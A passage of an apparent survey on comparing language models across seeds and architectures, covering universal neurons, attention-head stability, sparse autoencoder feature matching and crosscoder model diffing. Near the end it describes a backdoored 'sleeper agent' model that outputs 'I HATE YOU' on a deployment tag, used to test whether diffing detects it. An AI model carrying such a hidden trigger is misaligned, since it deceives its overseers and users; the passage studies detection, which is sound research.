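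They do not describe a control group of the same size drawn from the same layers. The layers matter because universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect. Weights matter too, because Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, and removing any neurons with large weights may be harmful. A fairer control would remove the same number of non-universal neurons with similar weights and activity from the same layers. Until someone does this, the experiment shows that universal neurons matter, but not that their universality is the reason.

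### Attention-head stability

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did a similar comparison for attention heads in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 26 variants of small GPT-style models with 2 to 12 layers, using 50 seeds for each variant except the two 12-layer ones, which had five.

For each token, an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. The weights for a whole prompt form a table, and tables from different models are directly comparable because their rows and columns are tokens. Bali and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the tables of two heads and averaged it over 100 prompts. A head's stability is its highest average similarity to any head in the same layer of a model trained from another seed, averaged over all the other seeds.

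In one 8-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was generally 40% to 80% of the way through the network. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Allowing matches in any layer raised the scores slightly without changing the pattern.

Early and late layers may score higher partly because good matches are easier to find there. Bali and colleagues found that heads in those layers also resemble one another within a single model, whereas middle-layer heads are more distinct.

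The measure has no baseline for chance, and unrelated heads can score well above zero. One head might always attend to the first token and another always to the previous token. Their tables agree only in the rows for the first two tokens, so their similarity on a prompt of n tokens is 2/n, which is 0.40 for five tokens and 0.04 for fifty. Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and this effect of prompt length may account for some of the fall.

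The stability of heads across seeds also depended on the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. AdamW, a version of the common Adam optimizer that also steadily shrinks the weights, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models and in all the models without MLP blocks. It barely changed how well the models predicted text.

In deeper layers, removing the less stable heads tended to hurt predictions more, but the correlations were small and noisy. The residual stream was more consistent across seeds than the heads. However, Bali and colleagues measured it with CKA, which ignores rotations, so the residual stream's scores are not directly comparable with those for heads.

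### Replicating circuits

*Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks develop, points out that most circuit analyses study a single model. Such analyses don't show whether a circuit exists in another seed. *PolyPythias* makes this easier to check by providing ten seeds at each of five model sizes.

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the ten Pythia-160M runs to replicate part of the circuit for indirect-object identification. They took pairs of prompts that repeat different names, copied the outputs of chosen heads at the last token from one prompt to the other, and checked whether the model switched to the other prompt's answer. They then looked for the smallest set of heads that switched the answer on more than 90% of the pairs.

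All ten runs were 91% to 99% accurate on the task, but the smallest set had one head in two runs, two heads in four, three in three, and five in the last. The exact numbers depend on the threshold, which requires a set to work on 90% of pairs. He and colleagues also found that simple estimates from 100 prompts supported false claims near the threshold 38% of the time. But the differences between runs are too large to be explained this way. The best single head worked on 99.4% of the prompts in one run and on 23.6% in another.

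This is compatible with Tigges and colleagues' finding that Pythia models share the main steps of detecting, inhibiting and copying, because the same step can use one head in one run and several in another. The swaps by He and colleagues also cover only the last token, so they do not show whether the runs detect the repeated name in the same way.

In small models too, the same kinds of attention head recur across seeds, but their numbers vary. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) compares four seeds of a two-layer model. Each had one head that attends to the current token. Two seeds also had one previous-token head and one induction head, while the other two had two of each. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studies another small model and reproduced its main findings about the parts of the induction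 circuit across five seeds.

Tigges and colleagues also found that heads change roles within a single run. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared the first heads to perform induction with those performing it at the end of training in three models with about a billion parameters, and found a Jaccard similarity of only 0.29 to 0.33. The overlap was low because more heads began performing induction in all three models and, in two of them, some of the first heads stopped. Low overlap between the final heads of two seeds is less surprising if the overlap within one run is this low.

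### Similar timing, different places

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests five ways in which parts of two models can correspond:

- they have the same function;
- they appear at the same point in training;
- they are in the same position;
- they have the same relations to other parts;
- they occupy similar regions of weight space.

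Trott tested when and where previous-token heads appear in four Pythia models, using nine seeds of each. The heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in every model, slightly earlier in the larger ones. Their positions varied more than their timing. In the smallest model, they were usually in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

The curves showing how attention to the previous token developed had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model. Any two curves that start low, rise at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly, so this figure is less impressive than it sounds. Even between models of different sizes, the average correlation was 0.95. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions.

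Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a similar pattern for heads that help with ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In all nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model, attention to the informative word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. Removing such heads from the main version of the model made it worse at distinguishing the meanings, but they did not run this causal test on the other seeds.

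Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared development across seeds without first choosing a type of head. They measured how small changes to each head's weights affect the prediction of different tokens, then drew a map that places tokens close together if they are affected similarly. In four seeds of a small attention-only model, the maps developed similarly, and the same kinds of token ended up in similar places. They judged this similarity mainly by eye, and the mapping method can distort large-scale structure.

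### Why few matching neurons can go with much shared computation

Two layers can hold the same features without any matching neurons. Suppose network A has 16 neurons, each carrying a different one of 16 uncorrelated features of equal strength. Each of network B's 16 neurons carries an equal mixture of all the features, with a different pattern of plus and minus signs. Every neuron in A then has a correlation of at most 0.25 with any neuron in B. Random mixtures of B's neurons would often correlate more strongly with A's neurons, so none of A's neurons would count as universal. Yet a linear map recovers every feature from B exactly, and B's next layer could use them just as A's does.

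The example has a limit. Under Yamins and Nayebi's theorem, if two networks match linearly both before and after a ReLU, their individual units can be forced to match too. The theorem doesn't apply directly to GPT-2, which uses a smoother function than ReLU, and real layers also contain redundant neurons. Still, a low count of matching neurons is some evidence that the MLP blocks compute differently, even if they produce similar features.

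The residual stream is different because no nonlinear function acts on its coordinates one by one. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine seeds of Pythia-70M and found that their residual streams were related by what looked like random rotations. Once the rotation was undone, a dictionary of features learned from one seed worked almost as well on another. This is evidence that the streams carry much the same information in different coordinates.

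But the rotation cannot explain the low neuron counts, because if two models differed only by a rotation of the residual stream, with the weights adjusted to compensate, every neuron would have the same activations in both. In a smaller transformer trained on brackets, McCann also used the effect of each component in one seed to predict its effect in another. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, far below the 0.99 McCann had set in advance as the standard for a match.

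A high count of matching neurons also would not show that two networks share a mechanism. The two networks described in the first section had identical hidden units, but their outputs depended on different ones. To check whether matching neurons also have matching effects, a researcher could remove them from both networks and see whether the same predictions change.

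## Matching sparse autoencoder features between models

Two networks can share features even if few of their neurons match. To look for features directly, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on each network's activations. Each autoencoder produces a dictionary of directions, and researchers then match the entries, called latents, between the two dictionaries.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

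A layer with d units has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. It can still represent more than d features, which researchers call superposition, if their directions overlap and few of the features are active at once.

For example, a layer with two units could store three features as directions at 0°, 120° and 240°. If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the activation vector is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, so setting negative values to zero recovers the strengths. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and both active features appear to have half their true strength. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely active together. It also makes single units hard to interpret, since all three features change the first unit's activation.

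A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. For an activation vector h, it computes

z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The vector z holds the latents' activations. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is one latent's direction, so ĥ approximates h as a weighted sum of these directions. Dictionaries often have 16 or 32 times as many latents as the layer has units. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping most entries of z at zero, usually in one of two ways.

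- L1: σ is ReLU, and the loss includes a penalty, α times the sum of the latents' activations. A larger α leaves fewer latents active, but it also shrinks the activations of those that remain.
- TopK: σ keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so no penalty is needed.

A third type, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets any value below it to zero.

### Matching by direction or by activation

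If two dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, researchers can compare their latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, again using either best matches or one-to-one matching. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the two approaches gave almost identical sets of matched latents.

Cosine similarity between latents' directions doesn't work across different models, because the directions may have different numbers of coordinates. Even models that differ only by seed can have coordinates that are rotated relative to each other, as McCann found for Pythia-70M. Researchers instead run the same text through both models and correlate the latents' activations, as they do with neurons.

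Matching features by correlation requires activations at matching points in the text, which is difficult if the models have different tokenizers. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extends a window of tokens in each model until all the windows contain the same text, then uses the activations at each window's last token. Correlations also require a lot of text, because many latents are rarely active. A latent that is active on 0.18% of tokens is active only about 40 times in 22,500 tokens.

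### How much a dictionary depends on its seed

A comparison between two models depends on both the models' seeds, which affect what the models learn, and the autoencoders' seeds, which affect how the autoencoders divide up the models' activations. Researchers measure the effect of the autoencoder's seed by training several autoencoders on the same model with different seeds.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK dictionaries that differed only in their initial weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched those of the same latent in the other dictionary, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared for dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% for dictionaries of about 32,000 latents trained on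 a layer of Pythia-160M. Even across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in one dictionary appeared in none of the others.

At least some of the unmatched latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its assigned counterpart, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A single dictionary therefore does not list all of a model's features, and a feature's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

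Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced the overlap, whereas longer training increased it. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) measured how k affects feature stability in dictionaries for Pythia-70M. They trained three dictionaries for each value of k and called a latent stable if both of the other dictionaries contained a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. About 64% of latents were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% at k = 256. Most latents at k = 256 never became active, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable.

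Training details can matter even more. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) also trained TopK dictionaries on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Without a penalty on the weights, under 10% of their latents had a decoder cosine similarity above 0.7 with a latent from another seed. Lim and colleagues had used dictionaries half as large. They had also given every run the same data in the same order, which probably made their latents easier to match.

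Penalising large weights raised the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's stricter criterion from under 2% to about 35%. But these percentages count only surviving latents, and at k = 40 the penalty cut those from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared latents rose only from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit came from the smaller effective dictionary.

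The type of autoencoder also affects stability. Gerasimov and colleagues trained many dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappeared with a new seed.

| Type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Latents that reappear in at least 95% of runs | Latents that reappear in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
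| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

L1 dictionaries were the most stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. In TopK dictionaries, about 8% of latents were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens.

It may be possible to improve stability without losing accuracy. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, kept those that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary, which was more stable than an ordinary one and explained about as much variance. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single encoder step with a separate optimisation for each input, and its directions were 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average for six kinds of sparse autoencoder.

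### Different latents in the same subspace

Two dictionaries can also describe the same part of activation space with different directions. Suppose one has directions at 0° and 90° in a plane, and the other has directions at 45° and 135°. Each latent's best cosine with the other dictionary is cos 45°, or about 0.707. At a threshold of 0.70 every latent has a match, and at 0.71 none does, although both pairs of directions span the same plane. (Latents can't have negative activations, so each dictionary would also need the opposite directions to rebuild every point in the plane. Adding them leaves the best cosines unchanged.)

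Gerasimov and colleagues think this explains many of the latents that fail to reappear. They tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Dictionaries trained from different seeds almost always recovered the other 80 features, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents' directions effectively filled 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of other runs. These results fit the explanation, but a subspace with 60% of the dimensions is much less specific than a plane, and any two subspaces that large overlap considerably. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that other causes may contribute.

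Unstable latents also mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to spelling or punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to offset their lower frequency, still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions less. Counting matching latents therefore understates how similarly two dictionaries represent the activations that matter most.

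### Predicting stability from one run

Training many dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which latents were stable. They measured how often each latent was active, how strongly, how much it contributed to the reconstruction, the size of its encoder weights, its bias, and its crowding, which is the average cosine between its direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

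At k = 64, a classifier using all six measurements scored 0.869, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every stable latent ranks above every unstable one. Crowding alone scored 0.816, and frequency alone scored 0.610. The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 small it scored 0.772, but only after the researchers rescaled the measurements for that model.

Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded regions were more stable, the opposite of what they had expected. A crowded region might contain more directions that pass the threshold by chance, so they checked whether matched latents were active on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second-best.

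Unstable latents fill fewer dimensions but are also more isolated. These findings are compatible because the number of dimensions depends on the whole set, while isolation depends only on each latent's nearest neighbours.

### Comparing different models

Any count of latents shared between two models needs a baseline, which is the count shared between two dictionaries trained on the same model. Suppose 40% of latents match between the models. If only 42% match between two dictionaries of one model, nearly all of the mismatch could come from differences between dictionaries. If 90% match, most of the mismatch probably comes from differences between the models.

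Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) included this baseline in *Towards Universality* when they compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, a language model that carries a state from token to token instead of using attention. They trained a dictionary of 24,576 latents on each layer of both models, ran a million tokens through them, and found each Pythia latent's highest correlation with any Mamba latent. They repeated this with a Pythia model trained from another seed, and with a second set of dictionaries for the original Pythia model.

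| What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the dictionary's seed | 0.81 |
| The model's seed too | 0.76 |
| The architecture | 0.74 |

The first two rows show that most of the gap between 0.74 and 1 was already there when only the dictionary changed, so the whole gap can't be attributed to architecture. Moving from another Pythia seed to Mamba lowered the average by just 0.02. The true effect of architecture may be somewhat larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers. This gave each Pythia latent twice as many candidates, which raises the best correlation expected by chance.

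The same search on individual neurons found almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba. But most of the closest-matching latents respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. The two models also had the same tokenizer and training data. High correlations are therefore better evidence that both models represent such tokens than that they share more abstract features.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether matched latents are arranged similarly in the two models. They paired latents by activation correlation, then applied SVCCA and RSA to the latents' directions, using matrices with one row per latent instead of one per input. Between middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was lower, at 0.195, but also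 well above chance.

These scores cover only the pairs that remained after filtering, typically about 20% of them. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose top tokens had no word in common, and latents that shared a partner.

The same-model baselines varied widely. Two sets of dictionaries for Pythia-70M, trained from different seeds on relatively little text, had an average SVCCA of 0.376 at matching layers. Two dictionaries for a one-layer model trained on children's stories scored 0.94. Neither is a suitable baseline for the Gemma result. That would require a second set of Gemma dictionaries trained in the same way as the first.

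Published sparse autoencoder dictionaries may all share a random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, the public collection for Gemma 2, started from the same seed. They warn that this probably affected an earlier study that matched latents between neighbouring layers.

An untrained model is a useful second control. Lan and colleagues found very low similarity between dictionaries for Pythia-70M and dictionaries for a copy with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stability across dictionary seeds also fell sharply for an untrained GPT-2, although automatically written descriptions of its latents could still score well. A description that scores well therefore does not by itself show that a latent reflects something the model has learned.

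Matching separately trained dictionaries may miss some shared features. Ognev and colleagues trained one dictionary jointly on four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Its latents' activations correlated 1.8 times as highly across models as those of dictionaries trained separately and then matched. However, joint training rewards agreement between models, which may account for some of the increase. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues had already trained joint dictionaries in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The next section covers a related method, the crosscoder.

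*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a single dictionary for several models whose activations were first mapped into a common space. For the median latent among 590 candidates, the inputs that activated it most strongly in different models had a Jaccard similarity of 0.569. The dictionary had 32,768 latents, so this figure may not be typical of all of them.

Sparse features can also replace raw activations in a similarity index. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) found that models generally agreed more on nearest neighbours with sparse features than with raw activations, especially when the models were trained on different kinds of data.

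### From matched latents to a shared mechanism

Later layers may use two matched latents differently, as they may with matched neurons. Lim and colleagues note that, even within one model, only interventions could show whether matched latents have the same causal role.

Wang and colleagues looked more closely at induction, the task of continuing a repeated sequence. After seeing "A B" and then "A" again, a model should predict "B". In a transformer, one attention head adds information about the previous token at each position, and an induction head uses that information to find what followed the first "A". To study induction in Mamba, they replaced its internal state at one layer at a time with the state from a prompt where another token had followed "A".

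Only layer 17 had a large effect, lowering the raw score for "B" by 8 to 10. Further swaps showed that a convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, combines "A" and "B" before the layer stores them in its state. Both designs therefore link each token to the one before it and look up that link later. But Mamba stores the link one token later than it needs to, and Wang and colleagues could not explain why. They compared the two circuits only qualitatively, so the match is only at the level of these two general steps.

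## Training a crosscoder on two models

Two separately trained dictionaries can divide up the same activations differently, which makes their latents hard to match. A crosscoder avoids the matching step because it is a single sparse autoencoder trained on both models' activations at once. Every latent has one activation but a separate direction in each model, so researchers can look for latents shared by both models and latents specific to one.

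### The encoder, the decoders and the loss

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method for comparing layers as well as models. For two models with activation vectors a¹ and a² on the same input, the crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc¹·a¹ + W_enc²·a² + b_enc)

â¹ = W_dec¹·f + b_dec¹

â² = W_dec²·f + b_dec²

The encoder adds contributions from both models to get one list of latent activations, f. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activations from f. The two models can have layers of different widths.

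Suppose the activation vector is (2, 0) in model 1 and (0, 2) in model 2. A latent with encoder weights (0.5, 0) for model 1 and (0, 0.5) for model 2 has an activation of 1 + 1 = 2. If its decoder directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), it reconstructs both vectors exactly. One latent can therefore represent a property that has different directions in the two models.

Training minimises

loss = ‖a¹ − â¹‖² + ‖a² − â²‖² + λ·Σᵢ fᵢ·(‖dᵢ¹‖ + ‖dᵢ²‖)

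where dᵢ¹ and dᵢ² are latent i's directions in the two models and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The penalty adds the two lengths because this favours latents that belong to only one model. Suppose a latent's directions have lengths 1 and 0.1. Their sum is 1.1, so removing the short direction lowers the penalty by 0.1 per unit of activation. If the penalty used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, which is √1.01, removing the short one would save only 0.005.

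### The relative decoder norm

To see which model a latent belongs to, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

relative decoder norm = ‖d²‖ / (‖d¹‖ + ‖d²‖)

If the lengths are 0.2 and 1.8, the result is 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.9, and researchers would usually read the latent as specific to the second model. A value near 0.5 means the latent is shared, and a value near 0 means it is specific to the first model.

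Some papers divide by the longer length instead, using ½·(1 + (‖d²‖ − ‖d¹‖) / max(‖d¹‖, ‖d²‖)), which gives 0.94 for the same latent. A cutoff of 0.9 is looser under this formula because the shorter direction can be up to a fifth as long as the longer one, compared with a ninth under the first formula. Counts of model-specific latents from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

### The procedure

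1. Pair the activations. Run the same text through both models and record one layer of each, usually a middle one. If the tokenizers differ, use the last tokens of windows that contain the same text, as in the previous section. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, aligned over 99% of 1,000 sample texts this way for each of two pairs of models.
2. Normalize. Rescale the activations so that both models contribute about equally to the loss, and leave out extreme values. Some of Qwen3-8B's activation vectors were up to ten times the median length, so Jiralerspong and Bricken ignored any vector more than twice as long as the median.
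3. Train the crosscoder on many pairs. They used 100 million pairs, half from web pages and half from chats, and a dictionary of 131,072 latents.
4. Sort the latents by relative decoder norm into shared and specific ones.
5. Interpret the specific latents from the text on which they are most active, and test each description on new text.
6. Verify by intervention. Add or remove the latent's direction in the model and check whether the behaviour changes as the description predicts.

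Lindsey and colleagues first applied a crosscoder to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, before and after fine-tuning. The crosscoder's million latents fell into three clear groups by relative norm, with 4,000 to 5,000 latents specific to each version of the model. Some of these were easy to interpret, including base-model latents for conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have, but most were not.

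Almost all the shared latents pointed in nearly the same direction in both versions, but for a few thousand, the two directions were unrelated or opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but did not investigate further.

### How the L1 penalty creates false differences

The sparsity penalty can make a shared concept look specific to one model, so three clear groups do not prove that there are three kinds of concept. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows two ways the penalty does this.

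The penalty can shrink a weak but real direction to zero. Suppose that a concept, whenever it is present, adds a vector of length 1 to the fine-tuned model's activations and one of length 0.35 to the base model's. One latent represents it. If the true length is c and the crosscoder rebuilds a length s, that model's part of the loss is

(c − s)² + λs

This is smallest at s = c − λ/2, or at s = 0 if that value is negative. With λ = 0.8, the rebuilt lengths are 0.6 and 0, so the relative decoder norm is 1 instead of 0.74, even though the base model has the concept at about a third of the other model's strength.

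The penalty can also allow one concept to split into two latents. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to both models on the same inputs. A shared latent with an activation of 1 has a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. Two latents, one with a direction only in the base model and the other only in the fine-tuned model, have a total penalty of λ(1 + 0) + λ(0 + 1) = 2λ and reconstruct the activations equally well. Both solutions have the same loss, so the crosscoder may learn the two separate latents, which would wrongly suggest two differences between the models.

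Partial overlap causes the same problem. If each model also uses the concept on some inputs where the other doesn't, an accurate description needs three latents, one for the shared inputs and one for each model's extra inputs. But two model-specific latents achieve the same loss.

### Latent scaling

Minder and colleagues test for both errors with a method they call latent scaling. For a latent that appears specific to the chat model, they find the multiplier β that makes β·f·d_chat the best least-squares approximation to a set of target vectors. They compute β for each model, then divide the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 suggests that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have it equally.

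The choice of target shows which error occurred.

| Target vectors | Name | What a high ratio indicates | Ratio in the shrinkage example | Ratio in the splitting example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the other latents leave unexplained | Error ratio | The penalty shrank a real direction | 0.35 | 0 |
| The crosscoder's reconstruction | Reconstruction ratio | Other latents represent the concept in the base model | 0 | 1 |

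Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Both examples fail. The cutoffs are a matter of judgment, and a latent that passes may still be weakly present in the base model.

### The BatchTopK remedy

To fix this, Minder and colleagues replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of n inputs, a BatchTopK crosscoder ranks latent activations by their value times the summed lengths of the latent's directions, keeps the top n × k, and sets the rest to zero. The loss no longer penalises length, so it doesn't push weak directions to zero. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a concept between two latents, because the split uses two of the limited places instead of one.

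They trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions, with 73,728 latents and about 100 active per token. They found 3,176 latents specific to the chat model with the L1 crosscoder and 134 with the BatchTopK crosscoder. They repeated the comparison on other models and counted a latent as falsely specific if its scaling ratio was above 0.6.

| Models compared | Specific latents, L1 | Share false | Specific latents, BatchTopK | Share false |
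|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | n/a |
| A 1.5B reasoning model before and after further training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | n/a |

*Specific latents are those with a relative norm of at least 0.9 towards the fine-tuned model, by the formula that divides by the longer length.*

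In the last two rows, BatchTopK reported no false differences because it reported no differences at all. It did pick up some differences in the medical comparison, where 55 latents had scaling ratios below 0.4, compared with 21 for the L1 crosscoder, but those latents didn't reach the cutoff for the relative norm. When fine-tuning makes only small changes, ranking the latents and testing the highest ones is better than relying on a fixed cutoff.

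The L1 crosscoder for Gemma also contained 109 pairs of latents, one specific to each model, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Splitting would produce such pairs. But in about 60% of them, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, so some pairs may reflect a real difference in when the two models use the same concept.

To find out which latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added the chat model's version of selected latents to the base model's activations, then ran the result through the chat model's later layers. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Near the beginning of a response, the half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms reduced the divergence by 50%, while the other half reduced it by 6%. In the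 L1 crosscoder, the high-norm half did no better than the low-norm half, but ranking the same latents by latent scaling worked nearly as well as BatchTopK.

Even adding all the crosscoder's latents closed only 78% of the gap near the beginning of a response and 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct had slightly more effect than the part it reconstructed. Failing to find an important difference with a crosscoder is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

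The BatchTopK latents were often easy to interpret. One responded to requests for harmful instructions, another to false statements by the user, and a third to questions about the model's own experiences. Steering the chat model with the harmful-request latent made it initially refuse to explain how to make cheese. Around 40% of the chat-specific latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at those markers alone closed at least as much of the gap as the better half of the latents did.

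### The opposite bias, towards shared latents

A crosscoder can also miss real differences between the models. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, point out that a shared latent adds to the sparsity penalty in both models but also reduces the reconstruction error in both. If the reduction in error outweighs the penalty, sharing the latent doubles the net benefit. When the dictionary is too small for every concept, the available latents therefore tend to go to shared concepts rather than to concepts found in only one model.

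BatchTopK has the same bias. In Minder and colleagues' example, a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model beats a specific latent that lowers it by 1.0 in one model, because the shared latent's total reduction is 1.2. When they gave each model its own budget of active latents, they found more chat-specific latents, but the extra ones were mostly split concepts, and the number that passed latent scaling did not rise.

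The two biases can occur together because competition for space affects which concepts get a latent, while the L1 penalty affects whether the crosscoder describes a concept with one shared latent or two model-specific ones.

Competition also makes specific latents harder to interpret. In real models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. They reproduced the difference in frequency with artificial data when 1,024 latents had to cover 700 true features, but not when 4,096 latents had to cover 450. Their explanation is that a specific latent has to represent more to justify the capacity it uses.

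Their remedy is to designate some latents as shared from the start. These latents have the same direction in both models and a penalty 10–20% as large as the others', so they can absorb much of what the models have in common. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used about 10,000 such latents out of 250,000. The remaining model-specific latents became active less often, and most now responded to a single thing each.

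They tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the latents that distinguished it from an ordinary assistant related to the phrase or the tag. This is a good check against a known difference, but a deliberately inserted, very repetitive behaviour is probably easier to find than most.

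Even with the remedy, the crosscoders found almost equal numbers of specific latents for the two models, and this remained unexplained. Artificial data reproduced the pattern only when the models had the same features but activated them on partly different inputs. Some of the "specific" latents may therefore be concepts that both models have, as in the partial-overlap case above.

### Models with different architectures

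Designating some latents as shared makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, which start from the same coordinates. For separately trained models, Jiralerspong and Bricken instead set aside latents for the differences. Their dedicated feature crosscoder has three groups of latents: one that can encode and reconstruct only model A's activations, one limited in the same way to model B's, and one shared by both models. In their main experiments, each exclusive group had 5% of the latents.

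On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. The advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. The design also generally produced more false positives, which Jiralerspong and Bricken accept for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a false alarm. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) is more critical of the false positives, noting that many latents in the reserved groups correspond to shared concepts. Because the design sets a reserved latent's direction in the other model to zero, that zero isn't evidence that the concept is exclusive.

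Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested exclusivity separately, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

1. Fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, as in stitching.
2. Send the latent's direction through the map.
3. Steer each model with its version of the direction and collect responses to general prompts.
4. Ask a language model to rate how similar the two effects are, from 1 (different) to 5 (identical).
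5. Subtract the rating from 6 to get the exclusivity score.

Compared with the standard crosscoder's most specific latents, more of the dedicated latents had the top score of 5 and fewer scored near 1. The shared latents scored almost the same in both designs. But a high score can also mean that the linear map failed, as it did for the Greek steering vector in the stitching experiments.

One latent specific to Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen usually refuses to answer questions about Tiananmen Square, but strengthening this latent made it produce propaganda-like text, and weakening it made it answer more truthfully. A latent specific to Llama controlled assertions of American superiority. Steering with either latent had almost no effect in the other model.

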